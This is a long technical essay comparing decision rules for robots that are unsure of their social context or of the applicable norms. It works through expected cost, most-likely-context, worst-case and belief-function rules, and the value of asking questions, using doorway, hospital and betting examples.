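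Even then, agreement between the two rules depends on how finely the robot divides its contexts. Suppose a designer splits "library" into "library, at the desk" and "library, elsewhere", each with a probability of 0.3 and the same norms as before. The boardroom, at 0.4, is now the most likely context, so a robot that acts on that context alone speaks, even though neither the building nor the evidence has changed. The expected costs stay the same because the two library contexts still have a combined probability of 0.6.

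The designer could fix the rule by adding the probabilities of all contexts that favour the same action. This would solve the problem in the split library, but a robot in the hospital would still speak, because 90% of the probability favours speaking and the rule does not account for how serious a mistake would be.

### What existing robots and agents do

Many robots follow some version of the most-likely-context rule. *Parametric POMDPs for Planning in Continuous State Spaces*, a thesis on robot navigation, notes that robots usually keep a full probability distribution over their position, but their control algorithms often treat a single position as correct. The thesis warns that this can cause serious errors when uncertainty is high. Pepper passes on only its best label for a room, so it must act on the most likely context.

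Another approach is to keep taking measurements until only one context is left. Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty*, describe teams of robots whose priorities depend on where they are. Underwater robots, for example, should prioritize avoiding ecological damage in a coral zone, but stability and saving energy among strong eddies. The robots visit landmarks where a joint measurement rules out some contexts. When only one context remains, they follow its priorities.

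This avoids the choice between the two rules, but it relies on the evidence from landmarks never ruling out the true context. The robots also measure their uncertainty by counting the contexts that are still possible, so a context with a probability of 1% counts as much as one with 60%. In the doorway, a robot like this would keep looking for evidence until it had completely ruled out one of the rooms, even if the meeting ended before the robot delivered its message.

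Oldenburg and Tan apply expected cost to uncertainty about norms. In their simulated orchard, an agent's reward is what it gains from an action minus the expected cost of breaking norms. The formula adds up the cost under every possible set of norms, weighting each by the set's probability. They consider this sum too difficult to calculate, so they use two simpler methods.

Because the costs of separate violations add up, the expected cost of an action is the sum of P(n) × v(n) over the norms it would break. With 68 candidate norms, the sum has at most 68 terms, and the learner already stores a probability for each norm. Planning is harder than computing this sum, because a farmer that is 40% sure it owes the cleaner some apples has to weigh this against everything else it could do in the next 30 steps. Overlapping norms are another problem, because an agent that believes in two nearly identical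 duties to clean the river would count the cost of one lapse twice.

One of Oldenburg and Tan's substitutes is thresholding, in which the agent obeys every norm whose probability is above a fixed value. If obeying a norm costs g and breaking it costs v(n), the agent should obey when P(n) × v(n) > g, so the threshold should be g / v(n). That is 0.5 for a norm that is twice as costly to break as to obey, and 0.05 for one that is 20 times as costly. A threshold of 0.95, the level at which Oldenburg and Tan count a norm as learned, would suit only norms that cost barely more to break than to obey. They suggest that thresholding may be appropriate when violations are costly, but that requires a low threshold.

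The other substitute is sampling, in which the agent draws a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, obeys it for a number of steps and then draws again. Oldenburg and Tan point out that this encourages exploration, which is useful when an agent is very unsure of the norms. But sampling is a poor way to avoid harm. A robot in the hospital that sampled its context would speak 90% of the time, at an average cost of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, which is close to the cost of always speaking (2) and almost twice the cost of staying silent (1).

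Sampling may also have led agents to abandon their obligations. In one experiment, newcomers who did not know the norms replaced agents who died. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps. Agents drew new norms every 10 steps and dropped any unfinished obligation that was missing from the draw. A farmer who was 50% sure of the duty to pay the cleaner, and needed 30 steps to do it, would have to draw that duty three times in a row, a one-in-eight chance. Newcomers would then see few payments and have less reason to believe in the duty.

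Oldenburg and Tan offer this only as a possible cause. Newcomers also had fewer chances to observe obligations, since each obligation applied to one role and only one other agent shared the newcomer's role. An agent could avoid the sampling problem by retaining an obligation until the agent fulfilled it or ran out of time.

Cranefield and colleagues instead have their agent obey its 18 highest-ranked norms, however unlikely. They call this conservative, because the agent may avoid routes that are actually permitted. Obeying an unlikely norm makes sense if breaking it would be much worse than taking another route, but their agent assigns no costs to violations, so it cannot make that comparison. It would also obey 18 norms whether the society had one or 40. They also mention obeying only the norms that are more likely than there being no norm. This applies the logic of the most-likely-context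 rule to norms, but the result would depend on their arbitrary prior odds.

### A car that stays unsure

In *Normative active inference*, Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025) simulated a self-driving car deciding whether to change lanes to let an emergency vehicle pass. The car uses active inference, a theory from the life sciences in which an agent chooses plans it expects to lead to the observations it prefers, with as little ambiguity as possible. If the line between the lanes is solid, crossing it is normally illegal and makes other drivers honk, which the car strongly prefers to avoid. It has a mild preference for reaching the other lane in normal traffic and a much stronger one in an emergency.

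The car initially assigns a 12.5% probability to an emergency. In its model, the probability of hearing a siren is 87.5% in an emergency and 12.5% otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the first siren raises the probability of an emergency only to 50%, and a second raises it to 87.5% if the situation has not changed.

With a solid line and no siren, the car stayed in its lane, but its confidence in this plan remained low. With a siren, it crossed the line despite the honking, and its confidence rose sharply as it crossed. Constant and colleagues argue that the low confidence is useful because it keeps the car responsive to cues such as the siren. If the car were certain it was in normal traffic, it would ignore the siren, and if it were certain of an emergency, it would always treat crossing as allowed.

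The simulation shows why a robot should keep its uncertainty, but it doesn't compare the two rules. A car that followed the most-likely-context rule would also cross once it had detected enough sirens, provided it carried its probabilities over from one moment to the next. The rules could lead to different actions while an emergency was possible but not yet likely, but Constant and colleagues did not simulate a car that ignored the less likely context. They also chose the car's preferences by hand to illustrate the idea.

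### Two logics for choosing under norms

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) describes a similar traffic problem. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission, and "doxastic" means that it also covers beliefs. A car should move right for an emergency vehicle, but it must not move right if a cyclist is there. Breaking the first norm has a weight of 1, and breaking the second has a weight of 2. The car has conclusive information that the emergency vehicle is coming but no information about whether there is a cyclist.

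Under this logic, the car chooses the action with the lowest total weight in the worst case it considers possible. Moving right has a worst-case weight of 2 and staying put has a weight of 1, so the car stays put. Under the expected-cost rule, it would move right if the probability of a cyclist were below 0.5. The worst-case rule ignores probabilities, so the car would still block the emergency vehicle if that probability were one in a million.

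Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging because the possible cases may not be equally likely. This is a good reason if the agent has only a list of possible cases, but a calibrated recogniser also gives a robot a rough probability for each case, so the robot does not have to treat them as equally likely.

They also show how a designer can write norms in terms of the agent's own beliefs, such as "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist". The car can then always determine whether the norm applies, and if its beliefs are true, the best action given its beliefs is also the best one given the facts. A standard type of optimisation program can find this action. However, a recogniser nearly always assigns some probability to a cyclist, so the designer still has to choose a threshold for ruling one out. The ratio g / v(n) is one way to set it.

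In the logic of *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026), by contrast, each possible world has a number for how desirable it is, and an agent ought to take the action with the highest average desirability. Cignarale applies this logic to a well-known puzzle in which ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts and a flood is coming. Rescuers can block one shaft with sandbags, which saves all ten miners if they choose the right shaft and kills all ten if they don't. If they block neither, one miner dies.

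With no evidence about which shaft the miners are in, blocking either one leads to five deaths on average and blocking neither leads to one. As with whispering, the best choice, here blocking neither, would be wrong if the rescuers knew where the miners were. They should block a shaft only if they are more than 90% sure that the miners are in it. A rescuer who was 60% sure and followed the most-likely-context rule would block that shaft, which would lead to four deaths on average.

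Cignarale treats all worlds as equally likely, an assumption Engesser and Ciabattoni object to, and leaves unequal probabilities for later work. Until then, a designer could imitate the unequal probabilities in the doorway example by including three library worlds for every two boardroom worlds.

### The closest experimental comparison

No published experiment seems to compare the two rules on a robot unsure of its social context. The closest is *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), which concerns instructions to robots. Small language models read a description of a scene and an instruction that could be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. They then had to choose whether the robot should carry out the instruction, ask a question or refuse. No physical robot took part.

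Derner set the costs in advance. Carrying out an unsafe instruction cost 20, an ambiguous one 5 and an impossible one 3, while asking about a clear one cost 1. To estimate the probabilities, each model classified the instruction ten times, and the program turned the ten votes into a distribution. One version then chose the action with the lowest expected cost. Another acted on the most probable type of instruction if its probability was above a fitted threshold, and otherwise asked. The average costs per instruction were:

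| Test set | Expected cost, votes only | Most probable type, votes only | Expected cost, better probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 0.372 | 0.367 | 0.277 |
| New kinds of robot | 0.117 | 0.077 | 0.052 |
| Smart-home navigation | 0.242 | 0.117 | 0.120 |

With the same votes, the expected-cost version did no better on household instructions and clearly worse on the other two sets, because it gave a small probability to types that received no votes. Suppose all ten votes are for "clear" and each of the other three types gets a probability of q. Carrying out the instruction then has an expected cost of 5q + 3q + 20q = 28q, and asking has an expected cost of 1, so the robot acts only if q is below 1/28, or about 3.6%.

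Derner's program estimated q from the household instructions. For Gemma 4 without a reasoning step, q was 3.8%, so this version asked about every instruction that received ten out of ten votes for "clear". In the tests with new kinds of robot, all 42 such instructions were in fact clear. Claude Haiku 5.5 without reasoning had the same problem.

The last column of the table uses better probabilities, which largely solved the problem. They combine the votes with the model's separate ratings of how ambiguous, impossible or risky the instruction is. Derner did not test the most-probable-type rule with these probabilities, so the last two columns differ in both the rule and the probabilities. The difference between the two columns' results was statistically significant only on the household set, and only for two of the six model configurations.

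A social robot that uses the expected-cost rule multiplies small probabilities by large costs, so a minor error in a small probability can change its decision. The most-probable-type rule also had a threshold, which makes it more cautious than a rule that simply acts on the most likely context.

### Objections to expected cost

The most common objection to acting on expected cost is that nobody knows the costs. Derner's costs are a stated preference and do not come from people who operate robots. Research on norm strength helps only partly, because people agree that "forbidden" is stronger than "frowned upon" but not on how much stronger.

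A robot with no explicit costs still acts as if it had some. If it speaks when there is a 10% chance that it is in a ward, it acts as if waking the patients were less than ten times as bad as not delivering the message. It is better to state this number so that a nurse can disagree with it. People may also find it easier to say how sure a robot should be before it speaks than to put a number on waking a patient, and the designer can calculate the cost from their answer. If they want the robot to be 95% sure that it is not in a ward, waking the patients is 20 times as bad as not delivering the message.

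Rough cost estimates are often good enough. In the doorway example, the robot makes the same choice for any objection cost up to 2.9. Derner varied the cost of carrying out an unsafe instruction from 5 to 100. With the better probabilities, the average cost for new kinds of robot stayed between 0.050 and 0.091.

Another objection is that costs from different norm sets may not be comparable. Suppose a robot learns each context's norms separately and rescales the costs so that the worst action in every context costs 1. Speaking then costs 0 in the corridor and 1 in the ward, while silence costs 1 in the corridor and 0.05 in the ward. The expected cost of speaking is now 0.1, against about 0.9 for silence, so the robot speaks. The rescaling removed the information that waking patients is far worse than failing to deliver a message.

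The robot therefore needs one scale for how bad violations are across all contexts. This is possible if the same people can judge every violation, as a hospital's staff could for its corridors and wards. It is harder if one set of norms comes from a hospital and another from a family with its own customs. The robots that Rustagi and colleagues describe don't need a common scale, because they need only a ranking of priorities within each context. But they can't use these rankings to choose an action when two contexts are both possible, so they have to identify the context first.

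A norm that is unlikely to apply can also dominate the decision if breaking it is very serious. If waking a patient cost 10,000, the robot would stay silent whenever the probability of a ward was above 0.01%, which might be nearly everywhere. Probabilities this small are unreliable. To show with 95% confidence that something happens in fewer than 0.01% of cases, a developer would need about 30,000 test images with no instances of it. Derner's results show the effect on a smaller scale. When an unsafe action cost 100 instead of 20, the votes-only version would have asked about unanimously clear instructions in five of the six model configurations, and its average cost for new kinds of robot rose from 0.117 to 0.224.

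A designer could tell the robot to ignore any context with a probability below 1%, but the robot would then ignore ten kinds of ward at 0.9% each, although their combined probability is 9%. Setting an upper limit on costs seems safer, because the robot would still take every context into account. The worst-case rule doesn't solve the problem, because it gives even the least likely context full weight. The most-likely-context rule has the opposite fault, because it ignores a 10% chance that the robot is in a ward, however bad the result would be.

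A compromise may also look strange to everyone present. People in a boardroom might wonder why the robot is whispering. If it had acted as though it were in the library, they could have seen the mistake and corrected it.

This is an advantage of the most-likely-context rule. However, the expected-cost rule averages the costs of actions, not the actions themselves, so it doesn't necessarily produce compromises. If a halfway action is wrong in every context, like aiming between the two click positions, its expected cost is high and the robot will not choose it. If people dislike puzzling behaviour, the designer can add that dislike to the cost of whispering.

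This criticism is stronger when a robot makes several decisions. Suppose the robot also has to cross the room, that failing to cross costs 1, and that an objection to walking costs 2. The average probability of an objection is 0.348 for talking and 0.326 for walking, so a robot that considers each action separately will do both. In either room, most people object to one of the two actions. Doing both still has the lowest expected cost if the costs add up. But if a second objection would get the robot removed from the building, it has to compare whole plans rather than single actions.

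Computation also becomes a problem when a robot compares whole plans. A single decision is easy, since eight contexts and 14 actions require only 112 multiplications, but finding the best long sequence of actions under uncertainty is generally intractable. *Acting under Uncertainty* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien, 1996) explains this problem for robot navigation and therefore compares several simpler strategies in simulation and on a robot.

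The most-likely-context rule is attractive here because the robot has to plan for only one context. The robot could instead make one plan for each plausible context and choose the plan with the lowest expected cost across all of them. It would then stay silent in the hospital, but it would not consider whispering in the doorway, because whispering is not the best plan for either room. The designer would have to add some cautious plans to the list.

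### The parallel with moral theories

Philosophers similarly disagree about what people should do when they are unsure which moral theory is right. One view, My Favourite Theory, is that they should follow the theory they find most probable. The main alternative is to weight each theory's assessment of an action by the probability that the theory is true.

Critics of My Favourite Theory raise the same objections that the hospital and library examples illustrate. Under the theory, someone who is 51% sure that eating meat is harmless would ignore a 49% chance that it is a serious wrong. Splitting a theory into two slightly different versions can also change which theory is the favourite, just as splitting the library in two made the boardroom the most likely context.

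Its defenders reply that moral theories have no common scale. One theory may count only well-being while another forbids lying whatever the consequences, and it is unclear how to measure the wrongness of a lie in units of well-being. They also object that an improbable theory could dominate every decision if it assigns enormous stakes.

These replies are less convincing for a robot in a doorway. Whether the room is a library is an ordinary fact, so a developer can check how often the robot gets it right and correct its probabilities. The costs of its actions also depend mainly on how people react, which the developer can compare between a library and a boardroom.

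## Choosing an action, or asking, with belief intervals

The expected-cost rule needs one probability for each outcome, but a belief interval gives only a range. In the doorway, the robot's interval for "talking is permitted here" is [0.36, 0.84], which means a mass of 0.36 in favour, 0.16 against and 0.48 uncommitted. If an objection costs 2, the expected cost of speaking is about 0.32 if all the uncommitted mass counts in favour, and 1.29 if it all counts against. Silence costs 1, which lies between these two values, so the interval alone does not determine which action is better.

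Strat (2013), in *Making Decisions with Belief Functions*, points out that no theory can prescribe an action in such cases without a further assumption. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, reviews the rules that researchers have proposed. Applied to the doorway, the main ones give these results:

| Rule | Speaking | Silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | cost 1.29 | cost 1 | silence |
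| Best case | cost 0.32 | cost 1 | speak |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | cost 0.80 | cost 1 | speak |
| Minimax regret | regret 0.64 | regret 0.84 | speak |
| Pignistic probability | cost 0.80 | cost 1 | speak |
| Interval dominance | cost 0.32 to 1.29 | cost 1 | no verdict |

### How the rules treat missing evidence

The worst-case rule counts all the uncommitted mass against an action. That is reasonable if a mistake would be disastrous, but it can also keep a robot from learning. A new robot with the interval [0, 1] would compare a loss of 2 for talking with a loss of 1 for silence, and stay silent in every room. It would learn nothing about talking that way, so the interval would stay at [0, 1] unless the robot asked someone or watched other people.

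Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. With a weight w on the worst case, the robot speaks if

w × 1.29 + (1 − w) × 0.32 < 1

which holds for any w below about 0.70. Strat interprets w as the probability that the missing information will turn out badly. On that reading, the designer supplies the probability that the evidence did not. Another proposal sets w automatically from the amount of uncommitted mass, which would be 0.48 here and would also lead to speech, but Denœux considers it weakly justified.

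The best argument for Hurwicz's rule comes from Jean-Yves Jaffray, who extended the standard axioms of expected utility to belief functions. He added the requirement that an agent should not prefer one set of possible results to another whose worst and best results are both better. It follows that only the worst and best results in each set matter. Jaffray's version also lets the weight between them depend on what they are, so a robot could be more pessimistic about waking a patient than about causing mild disapproval.

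Denœux also describes a method that Shafer wrote up in 1982 but did not publish until 2016. For each goal, it adds the belief and plausibility that an action achieves the goal, then multiplies the sum by the goal's weight. The action's score is the total over all goals. If delivering the message has a weight of 1 and avoiding an objection has a weight of 2, speaking scores about 4.4 and staying silent scores 4. In this example, the method is equivalent to Hurwicz's rule with equal weights on the lower and upper expected utilities.

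Regret is an action's loss minus the loss of the best action in the same situation. Speaking to people who object has a regret of 2 − 1 = 1, and staying silent among people who would accept speech also has a regret of 1. Ronald Yager's version of minimax regret multiplies each mass by the largest regret possible in the situations it covers and adds the results. This gives 0.16 + 0.48 = 0.64 for speaking and 0.36 + 0.48 = 0.84 for silence.

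The weakness of this rule is that an option the robot would never choose can change its decision. Suppose the robot can also light up a "quiet please" sign, at a cost of 0 if people want quiet and 3 if they don't. With a regret of about 2.51, the sign is clearly the worst choice. But it lowers the best possible cost when people want quiet from 1 to 0, which doubles the regret of speaking to 1.29. The regret of silence becomes 1, so the robot now stays silent.

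Philippe Smets proposed dividing each mass equally among the answers in its set. The result is the pignistic probability, from the Latin for a wager:

BetP(x) = sum of m(A) / |A| over all sets A that contain x

Here |A| is the number of answers in A. With the two answers "permitted" and "not permitted", each gets half of the uncommitted 0.48, so the probability that talking is permitted is 0.60. The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, as usual.

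This probability depends on how finely the designer divides the answers. With the frame {obligatory, optional, forbidden}, two of the three answers count as permitted, and the probability rises to 0.68. If the designer divides "not permitted" into "frowned upon", "unacceptable" and "forbidden", the probability falls to 0.48. Speaking then has an expected loss of about 1.04, so the robot stays silent, even if all three kinds of violation carry the same loss. Smets proposed that the agent settle on a "betting frame" before deciding, but Denœux notes that it isn't always clear how to choose one. He also cites a proof by Nic Wilson that finer divisions can move the result anywhere between the best and worst cases. The choice of frame therefore has the same effect as Hurwicz's weight but is easier to overlook. For this decision, the best frame seems to be the two answers "people accept it" and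 "people object", because nothing else affects the loss.

Interval dominance adds no assumption. It rejects an action only if its best case is worse than another action's worst case, so it often leaves several actions standing. Even so, it can be useful when there are more options. With the earlier costs for speaking, whispering and staying silent, and the masses of 0.45 on {library}, 0.25 on {boardroom} and 0.30 on both, the ranges are:

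- Speak: 0.90 to 1.50
- Whisper: 0.45 to 0.48
- Stay silent: 0.40 to 0.64

The robot can rule out speaking, whatever it assumes about the missing evidence. Whispering and silence both remain options, but the worst-case, regret and pignistic rules all rank whispering higher. Hurwicz's rule does too, unless the weight on the worst case is below about 0.21.

Maximality is a stricter test than interval dominance. It compares two actions under the same probabilities, whereas interval dominance compares the best case of one with the worst case of the other. In an example with four investments, Denœux shows that interval dominance rejects none and maximality rejects two. In the doorway example, maximality still rejects neither whispering nor silence.

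### Losing for certain

Critics of belief functions often test them with bets. If an agent would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, something is wrong with its beliefs or with how it acts on them.

Kerkvliet and Meester (2017), in *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions*, show that an agent can hold an interval without incurring such losses. They interpret belief as the highest price at which an agent would buy a bet that pays 1 if a proposition is true, and plausibility as the lowest price at which it would sell that bet. The robot in the doorway would buy a bet on "talking is permitted" for up to 0.36 and sell one for at least 0.84. Between those prices it would do neither. The usual argument that beliefs must be probabilities assumes that the two prices are equal. Without that assumption, an agent can also avoid a sure loss with a belief function.

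This defence covers the bets an agent makes at one time. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, use the three prisoners puzzle to explain why updating is a separate problem. Under Dempster's rule, prisoner a's belief that he will live rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name the jailer gives. Before asking, he would pay 0.65 for a bet that pays 1 if he dies, which he values at 0.67. Afterwards, he would pay 0.45 for a bet that pays 1 if he lives. Together, the bets would cost him 1.10 and return exactly 1 whether he lives or dies.

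Smets argued for pignistic probabilities partly because an agent forced to bet needs a probability to avoid sure losses. But converting beliefs to pignistic probabilities does not solve the updating problem. Prisoner a's pignistic probability of living makes the same jump under Dempster's rule. Under Fagin and Halpern's conditioning, it falls from 1/3 to 1/4, the middle of his interval [0, 1/2], whatever the jailer says. Under either rule, a bettor who knows how he updates can profit from him. Paul Snow disputed in 1998 that Smets's system avoids sure losses, and Denœux reports that Smets wrote a rebuttal that was never published.

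A robot could waste effort in much the same way as a gambler could lose money. For example, it might prepare to deliver its message in writing, ask a question, and then switch to speech whatever the answer. Shafer replies that Dempster's rule does not apply to the prisoners example, but this helps only if the robot can recognise cases where the rule does not apply.

### Turning down a sure gain

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues against imprecise beliefs using two bets, offered one immediately after the other. Bet A loses $10 if a proposition is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the same proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent knows in advance that both bets will be offered. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga argues that no rational agent would refuse both.

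Suppose a robot's belief interval for "talking is permitted here" is [0.36, 0.84]. The worst-case expected loss is $5.95 for Bet A and $1.06 for Bet B. A robot that judges each bet separately by its worst case refuses both. Interval dominance allows refusing either bet, so a robot using it might also refuse both.

Elga considers several ways to repair this:

- **Use the midpoint.** The agent bets as if its probability were the centre of the interval. It then takes at least one bet, but if the evidence is too vague for an exact probability, it seems odd that it should fix exact betting odds.
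- **Narrow the interval after acting.** An agent that refuses Bet A drops the probabilities that would have favoured it. But then its own choice changes its opinion without any new evidence.
- **Stick to a plan.** An agent that refuses Bet A resolves to take Bet B. Elga objects that someone who cares only about money has no reason to keep the resolution.

The second repair would be bad for a robot, because each time it stayed silent it would become more convinced that talking was forbidden. The objections to the other two seem less serious. A designer can build a robot that keeps its plans, whether or not a perfectly rational agent would have a reason to. The interval is still useful to a robot that acts on the midpoint, because the robot can use the interval's width to decide whether it needs more evidence.

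Looking ahead also solves the problem here. A worst-case robot that has already taken Bet A would take Bet B too, because doing so turns an expected loss of up to $5.95 into a certain gain of $5. If it foresees this, it takes Bet A. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, also argues that a forward-looking rule gives the right answer, but presents a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to avoid. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong.

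Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, raises a more practical worry, that agents with ranges of probabilities will bet in unstable and unpredictable ways. If a robot picks arbitrarily among the actions its rule allows, it may speak in a room on Monday and stay silent there on Tuesday with the same evidence. People could then find it hard to learn what to expect from the robot. A fixed tie-breaking rule, such as using the pignistic probability to choose among the allowed actions, would prevent this.

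### Paying not to know

For a robot that can ask questions, the most relevant coherence problem is that some decision rules can lead it to reject information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with precise probabilities never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it acts. The evidence lets the agent choose the best action in each case instead of one action for all cases, which is at least as good on average.

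The proof fails for intervals. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives an example with two urns that hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1, so it is worth 1 on average, because the probability of black is exactly 0.5. If the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1. A worst-case agent would then decline the bet and get nothing, so it would pay almost 1 to avoid learning which urn was selected.

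A robot with belief functions can also prefer not to hear an answer. Suppose talking is allowed in exactly one of three rooms, chosen at random, and the robot is in room a. Staying silent costs 1 and an objection now costs 1.2, so speaking has an expected cost of 0.8 and the robot would speak. It can first ask a caretaker to name, from the other two rooms, one where talking is forbidden. This is the prisoners' puzzle again. With Fagin and Halpern's conditioning, the interval for talking being allowed in room a becomes [0, 1/2] whichever room the caretaker names. The worst-case cost of speaking is then 1.2, so the robot stays silent. It would therefore accept an added cost of up to 0.2 to keep the caretaker from answering.

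Bradley and Steele show that a more permissive rule, which rejects only actions that are worse under every probability in the set, never requires an agent to pay to avoid evidence, though it sometimes allows it. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari, 2023) argues that such agents still value evidence in a weaker sense, because they treat their better-informed future selves as experts. That may be enough to defend their rationality, but a designer who wants a robot to ask questions should avoid the worst-case rule, at least for deciding whether to ask.

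### Converting late

*A Belief-Function Based Decision Support System* (2013) describes Smets's two-level model, in which an agent holds its beliefs as belief functions and derives a probability from them only when it must decide. Delaying the conversion matters because the resulting probability no longer shows how much mass was uncommitted.

The robot's masses for its context convert to probabilities of 0.6 for the library and 0.4 for the boardroom. Suppose it then hears a remark that puts a mass of 0.5 on {boardroom} and 0.5 on the set of both rooms. If the robot combines the masses by Dempster's rule before converting them, the probability of the boardroom is 0.61. If it converts first, the probability is 0.57. Converting first turns the robot's lack of evidence into evidence for the library, which then counts against the remark.

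*Active Inference for an Intelligent Agent in Autonomous Reconnaissance Missions* (Schubert, Kamrani and Gustavi, 2025) uses late conversion in a simulated surveillance drone. The drone keeps a map on which each cell has one mass for "a target is here" and another for "no target is here". At each step, it converts the map to pignistic probabilities and compares them with a Bayesian estimate based on its latest observations. It then moves towards the position with the lowest sum of disagreement and surprise. The masses remain on the map for later updates, and the evidence gradually spreads to neighbouring cells.

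But the drone chooses where to look using the converted probabilities. A cell with no evidence and a cell with strong, evenly balanced evidence would both have a pignistic probability of 0.5, although another look at the first should be more informative. A social robot deciding whom to ask would have the same problem if it used only the converted probability.

### What is worth asking

For a Bayesian robot, a question is worth the amount by which the answer is expected to lower the cost of its next action. In the doorway, with a probability of 0.6 for the library and known endorsement rates, the robot would speak at an expected cost of 0.70. Its options for finding out more are:

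| What the robot learns first | Expected cost afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | |
| Which room it is in | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Whether the person present would object | 0.348 × 1 = 0.35 | 0.35 |

If the robot learns that it is in the library, it stays silent, with a loss of 1. If it learns that it is in the boardroom, it speaks, with no loss. Asking about the norm is worth more than asking about the room because 42% of people in the library accept talking, and knowing the room doesn't reveal whether this person is one of them. The robot should therefore ask about the norm first. Once it has the answer, it doesn't need to know the room to make this decision.

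This assumes that the robot asks the person who might object. If it asks one patron and a different one will hear the message, the answer only helps it infer which room it is in. A yes raises the probability of the boardroom to 0.61 and lowers the expected loss from speaking to 0.45. A no means that the robot is in the library, where it stays silent, with a loss of 1. The expected loss after asking is 0.652 × 0.45 + 0.348 × 1 = 0.64, so asking reduces it by only about 0.06, less than asking about the room would. It would be better to ask a librarian who can decide for everyone.

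Asking is also less valuable when the answer is unreliable. If the person answers correctly only 80% of the time, the value of asking about talking falls from 0.35 to 0.15.

The ranking of the questions can also change if the robot has several things to do. Suppose it also has to walk across the room, with the same losses for an objection and for failing to cross. Knowing what kind of room it is adds 0.14 for walking, for a total value of 0.24. A third action like walking would raise the total to about 0.38, slightly more than the value of asking only about talking. The robot should therefore ask about talking if it has a single message to deliver, but should probably ask what kind of room it is if it is about to spend the afternoon there.

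### Using the interval to decide when to ask

When the probability of an objection, q, is known only as an interval, the value of asking is also a range. A robot that would otherwise speak has an expected loss of 2q. If it asks first, it stays silent whenever the person would object, which lowers the expected loss to q, not counting the loss from asking. The question is therefore worth q, which is between 0.16 and 0.64 in the doorway. Asking is worthwhile under every probability in the interval if the loss from asking is below 0.16, and under none of them if it is above 0.64. Between these values, the robot has to use one of the decision rules again.

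A simpler policy would be to ask whenever the interval includes the break-even probability, which is 0.5 here. With [0.36, 0.84], the robot would ask. If it knew both endorsement rates exactly, its interval would be [0.565, 0.739], and it would speak without asking. That would be a mistake if the penalty for asking were small, because between 26% and 44% of people would object, so asking would avoid an expected loss of at least 0.26. A narrow interval can mean that the robot knows exactly how divided people are, but it may still need to ask the person in front of it.

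The width of the belief interval is more useful for deciding whether to keep surveying the community. A robot that has heard 50 yeses from 100 patrons and one that has asked nobody both have a pignistic probability of about 0.5, so each faces an expected loss of about 1 whether it speaks or stays silent. But only the second robot, whose interval is [0, 1], has much to gain from asking another patron.

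A Bayesian robot can calculate the value of asking if it keeps its distribution over the endorsement rate. Starting from a flat distribution, one yes would raise the probability of acceptance to 0.67 and lower the expected loss from speaking to 0.67, while a no would leave the robot silent with a loss of 1. The question is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.33, or about 0.17. After 100 evenly divided answers, it is worth only about 0.005. The belief interval also distinguishes these two cases, without a starting distribution, but it doesn't provide a value to weigh against the loss from asking.

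The penalty for asking depends partly on how long it takes, which was only a few seconds per question for Pepper, and partly on how the robot asks. Asking "May I talk in here?" aloud breaks a norm against talking. If people object to the question as much as they would to the message, the average penalty for asking is 0.70, twice the value of the answer. The robot should show the question on a screen instead.

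Needless questions also add up, as when Derner's votes-only program kept asking about clear instructions. Derner treats one needless question as a fifth as bad as carrying out an ambiguous instruction. A designer would need to check that ratio with the people who have to answer, since someone who interrupts a meeting to read a robot's screen may consider a needless question much worse than that.
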